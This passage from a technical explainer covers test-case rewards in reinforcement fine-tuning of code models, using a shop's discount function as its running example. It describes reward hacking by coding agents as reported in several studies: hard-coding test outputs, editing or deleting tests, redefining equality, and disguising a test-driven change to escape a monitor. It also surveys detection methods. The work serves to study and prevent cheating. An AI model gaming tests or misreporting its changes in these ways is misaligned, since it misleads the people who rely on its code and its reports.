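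Five tests can still be too few if their outputs are easy to guess. Code that has nothing to do with the task would pass five evenly mixed yes/no tests about once in 32 tries. The chance that at least one such answer passes is 40 percent in a group of 16 and 95 percent in 96 tries. Five tests with large numbers as outputs would be far harder to pass by luck.

*Teaching LLM to Reason* (2025) filters problems by how guessable their outputs are. It trains models to work out an algorithm's result in words, without running code, so each test case has one fixed answer that the model could memorize. It removes problems with eight or fewer possible answers, then has a large model, Qwen2.5-72B, vote on whether each remaining problem is easy to guess, and removes the ones that are.

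Other recipes focus on test cases that the model can read. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) keeps DeepCoder's minimum of five tests and removes the example cases in problem descriptions. If a DeepCoder problem also appears in a collection with more tests, the paper uses that collection's version. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) has a narrower rule, which excludes problems whose only public test already appears in the question.

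Some developers use many more tests. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes a model that was trained on DeepCoder's problems, which have hundreds of tests each on average, and rewarded only for answers that passed all of them. According to *CodeScaler* (2026), the rStarCoder dataset has at least 50 generated inputs per problem. To get the expected outputs, its developers ran 16 solutions written by a model and accepted the outputs if most of the solutions agreed on all of them. *CodeScaler* points out that difficult inputs often cause disagreement and drop out. Most of the remaining tests may therefore be easy, even if there are many of them.

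Not everyone has adopted these precautions. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, published in October 2026, still uses the share of tests passed as its reward. Its 311 training problems come from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises that usually have three tests each, so DeepCoder's filter would exclude most of them.

An experiment in *CodeScaler* offers some indirect evidence on partial credit. The paper trained two versions of a reward model, which scores code without running it, on examples of good and bad solutions. One version counted a solution as good only if it passed every test, while the other required it to pass more than 70 percent, a standard that the constant True would meet in Amazon's even-number row. Each version was then used to train a coding model. The strict version led to a slightly higher average over four benchmarks, 38.6 against 37.9 percent,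 but the looser version did better on two of the four. *CodeScaler* attributes the lower average to logical errors in the partly correct solutions that the tests didn't catch. The difference is small and mixed, so it supports that explanation weakly at best.

### Reusing cases across rows

The 96 tries in the earlier calculation were for one row. If 100 reworded rows share the same ten cases, the job makes 9,600 tries at them. If the shop did this with its list of products on sale, under an all-or-nothing reward, 9,600 blind guesses would find the correct list about nine times on average. Since the 100 prompts are versions of the same task, a success on one would probably make the correct list more likely on the others. An all-or-nothing reward therefore protects a single row much better than it protects a hundred near-duplicates.

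With a fractional reward, the model would learn the outputs even faster. AWS recommends a batch size of 128 prompts, so all 100 versions could fit into one batch. Each update would then use 1,600 answers instead of 16, and the standard error in the earlier calculation would fall from 0.075 to 0.0075. The 0.1 difference between right and wrong outputs would be more than 13 times the standard error. Even the first update would almost certainly make all ten correct outputs more likely.

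AWS suggests starting with 100 to 200 examples and recommends more epochs for small datasets than for large ones, so the smallest datasets are repeated the most. It warns that small datasets can limit generalization and make results inconsistent when the wording of a prompt changes. But this warning is about the number of prompts, and a customer could respond by adding rewordings with the same test cases.

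Removing duplicates helps only if the detection method can recognize them. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* looks for short runs of words that its training problems share with the test benchmark. The same method could find lightly edited copies within the training data, but it might miss a request rewritten from scratch. The shop could find near-duplicates more reliably by comparing test cases instead of prompts, because all 100 rows would have the same ten test cases.

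Different tasks can share test inputs too. Suppose the shop trains the model to write three functions, for discounts, shipping fees and sales tax, and tests all three on the same ten orders. Memorized discounts don't help with shipping fees. But if the policy learns in one task that a branch for a member's $400 order affects its reward, it can special-case the same order in the other two, though it has to find the output for each task separately.

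Reuse also makes a rising training reward harder to interpret. To check its settings quickly, Nous Research sometimes trained on a fixed set of 64 problems that the starting model could solve only some of the time. With suitable settings, the training reward rose faster and more visibly than on the full dataset, which helped show whether training worked at all. But the same tests scored the model every time, so the rise could come from better programming, memorization or both.

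### The theory of reused held-out data

Statisticians face a similar problem when they check many models against the same held-out data. If an analyst chooses k models in advance and tests them on n held-out examples, the error in the measured accuracies grows roughly like √(log k / n). If the analyst uses each score to choose the next model, the error can grow much faster, like √(k / n). Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this in *The reusable holdout* (2015) with random labels, on which no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50 percent. They repeatedly used the held-out data to choose variables for a classifier, which then scored more than 60 percent on that data.

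Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, limits what each check reveals. It compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out examples. Otherwise it returns the held-out score plus some random noise and counts the check against a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the analyst needs new held-out data.

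Blum and Hardt studied the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where a public leaderboard scores each submission on hidden labels. In *The Ladder* (2015), they described an attack that needs no knowledge of the task. The competitor submits random lists of yes/no labels, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them.

This attack would work well on the shop's ten products. Out of 96 random lists, about 36 would have at least six correct outputs, and a majority vote among those 36 would get each output right roughly 98 percent of the time. Training on a response group has a similar effect, because it makes above-average lists more likely and below-average lists less likely, so the outputs the better lists share become more frequent.

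Blum and Hardt's defense, the Ladder algorithm, reports a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. For k submissions and n test cases, they proved that the error in the best reported score is at most about

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

leaving out a constant factor. With 96 submissions, this is about 0.11 for 10,000 cases and 0.88 for ten. Since scores run from 0 to 1, the guarantee is worthless for a set as small as the shop's.

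In both papers, reuse is dangerous because each round of scores influences the next round of answers, which also happens in reinforcement fine-tuning. But the cases that supply the reward are training data, not held-out data in the statistical sense, because the policy trains on their scores even though it never reads the cases. The guarantees also assume that the cases are a random sample of the inputs that matter, whereas the shop picked its ten by hand to test particular parts of the rule.

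Neither the Ladder nor Thresholdout would work well as a reward. The Ladder would repeat the same score for most answers in a group, which would leave the model little to learn from. Thresholdout's noise would partly average out over many answers, and training would have no reward once its budget ran out. Rotation changes the test cases instead of restricting the scores.

The theory may also overstate the danger for tasks like the discount function. A leaderboard competitor can usually see the test inputs and submit any label for each, while the policy has to write one function for orders it can't see. The guarantees also allow for an analyst who deliberately tries to fit the held-out data, whereas a language model starts with a strong tendency to write ordinary code. If the model can already write the correct function sometimes, training will probably reinforce that function long before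 the model has pieced together ten separate amounts.

The theory applies more directly to the validation rows. The policy doesn't train on their scores, but by default Amazon's service ends the job when those scores level off. It checks them at least once per epoch, and often every ten steps. A few dozen checks against several hundred validation cases reveal little about the cases, provided they aren't also in the training rows. The risk grows if the customer keeps running jobs and adjusting the grader until the validation reward looks good.

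## How can special-casing be told apart from an honest mistake?

The simplest measurement is the gap between an answer's pass rate on visible cases and its pass rate on hidden ones. A lookup table passes every case it contains and few others, so its gap is large. But a program with an ordinary bug can also pass the visible cases and fail some hidden ones. A bug may call for a clearer prompt or another test case, while special-casing may call for showing the model fewer cases.

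### What the gap can show

The table gives the gap for six versions of the discount function when the shop prints three cases and hides seven.

| Version of the function | Special-casing? | Visible cases passed | Hidden cases passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the printed cases, otherwise 0 | Yes | 3 of 3 | 2 of 7 | 71 |
| Takes the members' 5% off the already reduced price | No | 3 of 3 | 4 of 7 | 43 |
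| No $50 cap, with a branch for the printed $400 order | Yes | 3 of 3 | 6 of 7 | 14 |
| Applies the $50 cap only to members | No | 3 of 3 | 6 of 7 | 14 |
| Nothing for members below $100, with a branch for the printed $40 order | Yes | 3 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 0 |
| Whole rule | No | 3 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 0 |

Taking a further discount off the reduced price is a reasonable reading of the prompt. A function written that way passes the printed cases, because the $400 order reaches the $50 cap under either reading, but it gets three hidden orders wrong. Its gap is three times that of the uncapped function, even though only the uncapped function special-cases.

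The two versions with a 14-point gap have identical test results because both fail only the $800 order by a non-member. The function with a branch for the $40 order again passes every hidden case, so it has no gap.

Honest mistakes often remain after a model runs the visible tests and revises its code. The model fixes the mistakes those tests expose, but others can show up only in hidden tests. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that between 5.6 and 18.8 percent of programs that passed all visible checks failed hidden ones. One program for validating web addresses passed every visible check but mishandled deep subdomains and encoded delimiters. In another setup, all 55 of a model's programs passed the visible checks, so the feedback prompted no revisions, but five failed the hidden checks. According to the paper, such failures result from limited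 test coverage.

The size of the gap is more informative than its existence. Suppose an honest function is wrong on 5 percent of inputs. With ten randomly chosen hidden cases, it has about a 40 percent chance of failing at least one, but only about a 1 percent chance of failing three or more. A plain lookup would usually fail most of the ten. Counting failures therefore helps identify plain lookups, but not patched partial solutions, which may fail as few cases as an honest function.

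A hidden case can also be wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) checked tests that a language model had written to block known exploits. Of the 105 tests that clearly passed or failed on the reference solution, 65 failed, often because of mistakes such as a wrong import path. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of grading errors, reports that when extended MBPP tests rejected programs that the original tests had accepted, only about half of those programs were wrong. The shop can avoid some false alarms by first running its own correct discount function on every hidden case.

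Even failing a valid test shows only that a program is wrong, not whether the cause was special-casing or an honest mistake. *TestJack* audited 4,487 coding-agent solutions that had passed their benchmarks' tests. For each solution, a language model wrote new tests based on the task description, and the audit kept only those that the reference solution passed. It found that 34.4 percent of the solutions violated a requirement, but this figure includes both overlooked requirements and reward hacking.

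Two of its examples show the difference. One solution copied array elements in place, and its author overlooked that this gives wrong results when an array is assigned to a reversed view of itself. Another had to make a compressed snapshot smaller than a baseline file. It cut the data to one byte less than the baseline, which passed the official length check but made the file impossible to decompress. Both solutions passed the original tests and failed a new one. A comment in the second also showed the shortcut was deliberate: "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible".

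### Searching the code for copied values

A program can search an answer for numbers and strings that appear in the visible cases. This takes little enough compute to run on every answer, and it would find the lookup table and both patched functions. But it would also flag a correct discount function, which has to contain the rule's $100 threshold and $50 cap, because the visible cases include an order of $100 and a discount of $50.

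The shop could reduce these false alarms by flagging only exact comparisons with a printed input, such as `total == 400`, or tables that pair inputs with their outputs. An honest function would use `total >= 100` and wouldn't need either. But the narrower search is easier to evade, because a branch for totals between $399 and $401 handles the printed case the same way without containing the number 400.

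Copied values can have innocent explanations too. *EvilGenie*, a benchmark of reward hacking by coding agents (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), describes a solution that contained a list of expected outputs, including 33.4 and 929.0. The program computed the answer, then used the list to choose the number of decimal places, because the tests required a different precision for each output. The researchers didn't count this as reward hacking, although a search for copied values would have flagged it.

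### Changing the inputs

Running the code on inputs close to the visible ones gives better evidence. The table shows the discounts that four versions of the function give to members.

| Version of the function | Orders of $39, $40 and $41 | Orders of $399, $400 and $401 |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, with a branch for $400 | 1.95, 2, 2.05 | 59.85, **50**, 60.15 |
| Nothing for members below $100, with a branch for $40 | 0, **2**, 0 | 50, 50, 50 |
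| Applies the cap only to members | 1.95, 2, 2.05 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Whole rule | 1.95, 2, 2.05 | 50, 50, 50 |

Both patches stand out because the result changes at the printed order and changes back a dollar later. The check separates the two functions that had identical test results, and it also catches the patch that had no gap. It doesn't require expected outputs for the new orders. It misses the honest mistake with the cap, which the hidden cases are meant to find.

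The shop needs to test orders on both sides of the printed one. A non-member gets no discount at $99, $10 at $100 and $10.10 at $101, so a jump on one side can be part of the rule. A patch that covers a range of orders would also go undetected if the neighboring orders fell within that range. Names and other text may have no obvious neighbors, but where the names are arbitrary, a renaming check like the one for the train puzzles can replace small changes to the inputs.

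Another approach changes the prompt and samples new answers. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, gave models math problems in which the problem's ID number was secretly the correct answer. To test whether a model relied on this hint, they replaced it with a wrong one. They labeled a response as reward hacking if the model answered correctly with the correct hint but failed with the wrong one.

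The shop could similarly change the printed discount for the $400 order from $50 to $47. If the policy then wrote functions that returned 47 for that order alone, it would be special-casing. But the changed example would contradict the written rule, and even an honest programmer might add an exception to satisfy both. The test also measures how the policy tends to treat printed cases, so it can't establish how the policy arrived at a particular earlier answer.

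### Using a language model as a judge

A language model can read the code and judge whether it solves the general task. It can recognize a lookup disguised as a pricing rule, such as the `tiers` function. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues compared such judges with held-out tests and with checks for edited test files.

The benchmark first appeared in November 2025. It uses 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. For each problem, a coding agent gets a folder with the problem statement, a solution template, test cases and a script that runs them. The agent has ten minutes and can read, change or delete any of these files. Before it starts, the researchers remove a random 30 percent of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent.

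The agents tested were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the results for the 145 problems whose tests matched the problem statement.

| Result | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate and correct | 112 | 61 | 85 |
| Legitimate but incorrect | 31 | 51 | 54 |
| Hard-coded test cases | 1 | 3 | 0 |
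| Heuristic solution | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Changed the test files | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Deleted the test files | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A heuristic solution uses a method that works on many of the tests but not in general. For example, it might solve small inputs by trying every possibility and return 0 for all large ones. Gabor and colleagues treat this as misaligned behavior but not clear reward hacking.

Hard-coding was much more common on the other nine problems, where the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs or broke the problem's rules. Codex hard-coded answers to four of them, Claude Code to three and Gemini CLI to two. Some of these problems were almost impossible to pass honestly, so a customer who finds special-casing should also check the test cases for mistakes.

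Further tests ran all the models in a common framework. GPT-5 and o4-mini, the two models that Microsoft offers for reinforcement fine-tuning, hacked these faulty problems more often than Claude Sonnet 3.7, although Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest hacking rate on the sound problems. Newer Anthropic reasoning models hacked less than older ones, but the researchers caution that the newer models may instead hack on tasks harder than those in the benchmark.

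#### How well each detector worked

On the 145 sound problems, nine solutions passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Only two of these were hard-coded. Three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Each honest attempt failed just one held-out test.

The held-out tests also did not detect some of the behavior, since three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed all the visible and held-out tests. At least two of its three hard-coded solutions failed some visible tests, so a search limited to answers that passed all the visible tests would not have found them.

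The model judges performed better. They received the problem statement and the final code, but not the test cases. On the sound problems attempted by Codex and Claude Code, GPT-5 had no known misses and one false alarm, for a legitimate solution with an adjustable parameter. On the faulty problems, it had two misses and two false alarms. Both misses involved an incorrect test case, and a judge that hadn't seen the case could easily mistake code written to satisfy it for an ordinary error.

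This evidence is limited, despite the low error counts. The 308 submissions from the two agents contained only 12 confirmed instances of reward hacking, mostly on the faulty problems. The researchers also reviewed mainly solutions that at least one detector had flagged, so they could have missed hacks that no detector caught. Competition problems are also probably easier to judge than large software projects. GPT-5's overall false-alarm rate was 1 percent, which Gabor and colleagues contrast with 4.6 percent in a study of more complex tasks by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

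The reported rate also depends heavily on how reward hacking is defined. GPT-5 classified 4.5 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions as reward hacking under a strict definition, but 25.3 percent when heuristic solutions counted. A customer who uses a model judge therefore has to decide in advance whether a partial method that happens to pass the tests is acceptable.

File-edit checks can't detect special-casing, which leaves the test files untouched. They also don't apply to the discount task, where the policy returns code and has no files to edit. They did show that Gemini CLI changed the test script once, although its solution also passed the original script. It deleted the script in five or six other runs, but only after its correct solution had passed the tests, perhaps because its training had taught it to clean up temporary files.

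Judges may do better when they can compare several answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of artificial hacks by coding agents, in which showing a detector ten attempts together raised its average F1 score from 0.45 to 0.63. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are hacks, with recall, the share of hacks that the detector finds. For hacks that the study called semantic, the score stayed between 0 and 0.4. In reinforcement fine-tuning, each response group already provides several answers to compare.

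### Measuring how much reasoning the answer needed

A model can write plausible reasoning for an answer it has copied, so Wang, Joshi and colleagues developed TRACE, which measures how early in its reasoning a model can earn the reward. The method assumes that a shortcut takes less work than solving the task.

TRACE cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer immediately at each one, and scores the answers. For math problems, it samples five answers at each point and averages their rewards. For code, it takes one answer and uses the share of test cases passed as the reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of the reasoning used.

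Suppose the cuts come at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the reasoning. A policy that works out a solution step by step might earn rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, while one that copies printed outputs might earn 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Joining the points with straight lines gives

step-by-step solution: 0.25 × (0/2 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 1/2) = 0.375

copied outputs: 0.25 × (0.8/2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2) = 0.975

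TRACE flags an answer if its score is higher than the model's average before training. If the model already used the shortcut before training, this threshold would be too high and TRACE would miss some hacks.

The researchers trained models in environments with deliberate loopholes. In one math environment, the problem ID contained the answer, and in a programming environment, the prompt contained a complete solution. Other environments had a faulty grader that accepted any negative number as a math answer, or any program that contained the word "else". The researchers compared TRACE with a judge that read the model's reasoning. On a 3-billion-parameter model with leaked answers, TRACE's F1 score for math was close to 1, and the judge's was about 0.7. For code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the judge less than 0.1, because the model's explanations of the copied programs looked reasonable.

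None of these loopholes consisted of printed test cases. TRACE would probably work for a ten-entry lookup on a hard task, because the model can copy everything it needs, as it could with the leaked solution. The discount rule is so simple that an honest model could also write the function with almost no reasoning, so honest and special-cased answers would both score high. A patched partial solution could score low, because the model may do most of the work honestly and add the branch at the end.

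TRACE also fails if the model writes no reasoning. One small model learned to skip it when the grader rewarded the word "else". Long-winded reasoning can make an honest answer look suspicious, because the model has the answer well before it stops writing. The researchers expect that penalizing high TRACE scores during training would teach a model to delay its shortcut until the end of its reasoning, though they didn't test this.

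### Comparing gradients

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRIFT, a method for detecting signs of a shortcut inside the model. GRIFT computes the gradient for each response, the direction in which the weights would have to change to make that response more likely. Copied and worked-out answers may require different weight changes even if their text looks similar.

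A full gradient has one number for every weight in the model, so GRIFT reduces it. It selects the five layers that change the model's internal representation the most, adds a small set of trainable weights to them, and computes the gradient only for those added weights. A random projection then compresses the result into a shorter vector, the fingerprint, which GRIFT scales to length 1.

A clustering algorithm sorts the fingerprints into two groups. A reviewer reads the 16 responses closest to the center of each group and decides which group contains the hacks. In the experiments, a strong language model played the reviewer. Each response then gets a score based on its squared distances to the centers of the hacking group, d_h, and the other group, d_n:

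score = e^(−d_h) / (e^(−d_h) + e^(−d_n))

A response at distances of 0.2 and 1.2 would score about 0.73, which means it probably belongs with the hacks.

On code with leaked solutions, GRIFT reached an F1 score of about 0.8, compared with 0.6 for TRACE and 0.1 for a judge that read the reasoning. On multiple-choice logic questions, where a model could earn reward by guessing, the scores were about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. GPT-5 provided the ground truth for the logic questions by judging the reasoning, so those scores measure agreement with GPT-5.

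GRIFT works best while both kinds of response are common. Its accuracy fell once more than 90 percent of responses were hacks, because the clustering algorithm tends to make the two groups more equal in size. It might also be less accurate at the start of training if special-casing were very rare. Because it sorts responses into only two groups, it works only if the largest difference between responses is the one the customer cares about.

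Wang, Pham and colleagues also used the detectors to select training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking became dominant, sampled new responses, and fine-tuned the model on correct ones that a detector classified as honest. The table shows how often the resulting 3-billion-parameter models solved test problems without relying on the leak.

| Training | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|
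| Checkpoint before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuned on responses selected by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Fine-tuned on responses selected by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| Reinforcement learning continued with the leak | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning without the leak | 48.4% | 36.5% |

GRIFT gave the best results of the three selections, but removing the leak from the prompts worked far better than any of them. On code, selecting by TRACE made the model worse. GRIFT requires access to the model's weights, so it is more useful to teams that train open models than to customers of a hosted service.

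### How the boundary blurs in real software

The discount function has a short written rule, so a reviewer can usually tell whether a branch belongs in it. But software projects often leave part of the intended behavior unwritten, so a good engineer reads the existing tests to find out what the code should do. Some code that *The Verification Horizon* classes as visible-test overfitting, such as code specialized to expected strings, may therefore be what the project needs.

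In the paper, the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models used an automated review to label a coding agent's actions during training. The review found visible-test overfitting in 30 percent of attempts, more than any of the six other suspicious behaviors it covered. Those attempts passed the final tests 51.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.0 percent for all attempts. Overfitting could still improve the agent's chance of passing, because the agent may resort to it mainly on tasks it would otherwise fail.

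For its training runs, the team built a monitor that checked the agent's full record of commands, file accesses and edits, and penalized suspicious patterns. On average across three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, the share of attempts that triggered the monitor fell from 37.8 to 1.3 percent, and the share that passed the tests without triggering it rose from 40.2 to 60.5 percent. The team used the same monitor for the penalty and the measurement, so some of the improvement could come from behavior it didn't detect, although the team kept adding new patterns. Most of the patterns the team describes involve looking up the original fix, which leaves clear evidence in the record. Opening a visible test is much weaker evidence, because an honest agent does that too.

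An agent's change to the Carbon date library shows why the two can be hard to tell apart. The agent added a condition for custom conversion factors. Its code had produced a duration of 6 weeks and 3 days, but the visible tests explicitly set the default factors and expected calendar arithmetic. The agent's reasoning refers directly to the tests, so a judge that read it could easily call the change overfitting. But other programs might also set the default factors explicitly, and they would need the same behavior. Tests with other dates and factors could show whether the condition works more generally, but someone who knows the library would still have to decide which results are right.

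Sometimes an agent can pass a test only by copying from it. In another task from the paper, the instruction was just "Code to delete a dataset", but the test required an exact output message that contained a typo. A sensible, correctly spelled message would fail, so an agent would have to copy the misspelled one from the test to pass. A search for copied values would then flag the agent, even if its code deleted datasets correctly.

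## What does hiding test cases prevent, and what does it cost?

A customer has less need to judge copied values if copying them earns no reward. The usual way to ensure this is to put a few test cases in the prompt, to show the format and clarify the wording, and have the grader compute the reward only from hidden cases.

### What changes in the update

In the earlier group of eight answers, the shop had printed all ten of its cases and graded on the same ten. One general solution and two lookups earned 1, and five failures earned 0. Suppose the shop now grades on ten orders that appear nowhere in the prompt, with an all-or-nothing reward. The two lookups fail, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0:

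average = 1/8 = 0.125

standard deviation = √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331

normalized advantage of the general solution = (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65

normalized advantage of every other answer = (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38

The push towards the general solution roughly doubles, from +1.29 to +2.65, while the push towards each lookup falls from +1.29 to −0.38. Lookups had been increasing relative to general solutions, but now they decrease relative to them.

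With a fractional reward, lookups can still earn a little when the test cases are hidden. Suppose the hidden cases are the shop's original ten, the printed examples are new, and both lookups return 0 for any order they don't contain. Both then pass the two small orders by non-members and score 0.2. Each gets an advantage of +0.08 in this group, which turns negative once the group average rises above 0.2.

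Hiding test cases also removes the benefit of patching a partial solution. When the $400 order was both printed and scored, a branch for it raised the uncapped function's score from 0.8 to 0.9. If the grader never uses a printed order, the branch neither raises nor lowers the score, so a policy that already tends to add such branches may keep adding them.

### How strong the hidden set has to be

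If a wrong answer gets each hidden output right independently with probability g, it passes all k hidden cases with probability g^k. The table shows how quickly this probability falls as k grows, and how many cases are needed to bring it below one in a thousand.

| Wrong answer | g | Passes 3 cases | Passes 10 cases | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses among five equally likely outputs | 0.2 | 0.8% | almost never | 5 |
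| Guesses yes or no | 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.1% | 10 |
| Is right on 90% of inputs | 0.9 | 73% | 35% | 66 |
| Is right on 95% of inputs | 0.95 | 86% | 60% | 135 |

The last two rows assume that the customer draws the cases at random from the inputs that matter. Random cases soon expose a guesser but often miss a program that is nearly right. Well-chosen cases can catch such a program with fewer tests. For example, if few orders are large enough to reach the $50 cap, random orders will rarely expose the function without a cap, but a single $800 order always will.

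The formula also fails when the cases resemble each other. The rule "return True if n is less than 5" passed all four cases in Amazon's even-number row, and would have passed ten more of the same kind, because they included no odd number below 5 and no even number above 4.

SWE-bench hides its grading tests from the coding agent, but wrong solutions can still pass if those tests are weak. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests and rescored existing solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 74.4 to 58.0 percent, GPT-5.2 from 69.0 to 51.6, and GPT-4o from 23.2 to 16.8, so between a fifth and a third of the solutions that had passed the original tests failed the stronger ones. Some of those solutions may have been correct, since stricter tests can contain mistakes. But in reinforcement fine-tuning with the original tests, the wrong ones would have earned full reward even though the model had never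 seen a test.

### ImpossibleBench

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models exploit visible tests by altering the tests so that no honest solution can pass. The shop could do the same by changing the expected discount on a non-member's $250 order from $25 to $26 without changing the prompt. A function that follows the prompt would then fail, and a function could pass only by treating that order as a special case. The share of altered tasks that a model passes is therefore its cheating rate.

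The benchmark alters tests in two ways. The one-off version changes a single expected output. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different output, so that the same order would need a discount of both $25 and $26. Zhong and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 software issues from SWE-bench Verified in both ways. For SWE-bench, they discarded any alteration that the original fix or an empty patch could pass. They had no reference solutions for a similar check on LiveCodeBench.

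The models could read and edit the tests, and they had up to ten submissions, with feedback on failures. The instructions told them not to modify the tests and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task. Many cheated anyway on the SWE-bench tasks:

| Model | One-off SWE-bench | Conflicting SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% | not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 50% |
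| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% | not stated |
| o3 | 39% | 49% |

(The paper labels only GPT-5's 76 percent as a one-off result. The other rates in that column come from the same chart, so they are probably one-off results too.)

On the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9 percent of the time. Part of the difference may come from tools. The LiveCodeBench runs gave the model none, and Zhong and colleagues found that models generally cheated more when they had fuller sets of tools. More capable models also tended to cheat more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

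#### How the models cheated

Some models edited the tests, some wrote special cases for particular inputs, and others wrote code that counted its calls, like the discount function that returns ten amounts in order. The most elaborate method was to redefine equality. In one task, a test required an error code to equal two different strings, and GPT-5 wrote an object that counts as equal to any string.

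On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, editing tests accounted for more than 79 percent of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods, each in more than 14 percent of their cheating. On the one-off tasks, OpenAI's models mostly cheated by special-casing. How much restricting the test files can achieve therefore depends on the model and the task.

#### Hidden and read-only tests

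Zhong and colleagues repeated the SWE-bench experiment with hidden tests and with tests that the agent could read but not change. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero. This was close to inevitable, because an agent that can't see an altered output has almost no way to match it. Most of the few remaining passes seem to have come from code written to accept a wide range of behavior. The result therefore shows that hiding tests removes the opportunity to cheat, but not whether the models would behave differently given another opportunity.

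Hiding the tests also lowered the pass rate on the original, solvable tasks, and read-only access restored it. Read-only access worked well against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests, but it can't stop a model from special-casing the test inputs or redefining equality. The model already can't edit the test cases printed in the discount task, so making them read-only wouldn't help the shop.

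The drop on solvable tasks probably overstates how much hiding the tests hurts honest attempts. A language model reviewed successful attempts on the original tasks, where the tests were visible, and flagged some as cheating. The researchers read a selection of the flagged attempts and found that most were cheating. Some of the passes that disappeared when the tests were hidden may therefore have come from solutions that special-cased the tests.

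#### Alternatives that keep the tests visible

Prompt wording made a large difference on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time with the loosest prompt, a request for code that passes all the tests, and 1 percent of the time with the strictest, which included an instruction to stop if a test was wrong. o3 still cheated 33 percent of the time with the strict prompt. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate only from 54 to 66 percent, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50 to 55.

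Letting agents stop and ask for human help was more effective on SWE-bench. When agents could submit a phrase that requested help and ended the task, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting version fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option lowered performance on the solvable tasks only slightly. For this behavior to last through reinforcement fine-tuning, the grader would have to reward such requests, because a policy that receives 0 for every request will learn to stop making them.

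Monitoring was less dependable. Language models that read the agents' records caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on LiveCodeBench, but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench. In one undetected case, Claude Opus 4.1 first wrote a correct fix that preferred the new names of two database settings. After the altered test failed, it reversed the preference and described the change as backward compatibility.

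In ImpossibleBench, models cheated more on altered versions of easy tasks, whereas in the train puzzles, shortcuts were concentrated among the hardest levels. These results seem to conflict, but every altered task in ImpossibleBench is impossible, whatever its original difficulty. An agent that quickly understands the code probably has more time left to find a way around the test. In the train puzzles, difficulty determined whether a model could solve the level honestly.

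#### Results for 2026 models

*The Memory Trap* (2026) reports cheating rates for newer Claude models on a benchmark that sorts cheating into the same methods, and which is probably ImpossibleBench. The paper studies agents that keep notes from earlier sessions, including harmless ones. Among runs that finished, the rates were:

| Model | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88% | 95% |
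| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 22% | 34% |

Newer models in this group tend to cheat less, but even the lowest rate is more than one run in five. The setup may differ from Zhong and colleagues', so these rates can't be added directly to their table. For Claude Opus 4.8, notes raised the share of all sessions with edited tests from 21 to 68 percent. Restricting access to the test files would have prevented most of that increase.

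*CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten task categories, also concludes that current frontier models are still highly prone to cheating. A customer therefore can't assume that a recent model will ignore the expected outputs it can see.

*ImpossibleBench* tests finished models, so it does not show where their cheating comes from, a limitation noted in its conference submission. Training can cause cheating. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that it could game, and its cheating rate on the altered LiveCodeBench problems rose from 3 to 38 percent. A model that rarely cheats before fine-tuning may therefore cheat often afterwards if the training grader rewards cheating.

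### Overfitting in program repair

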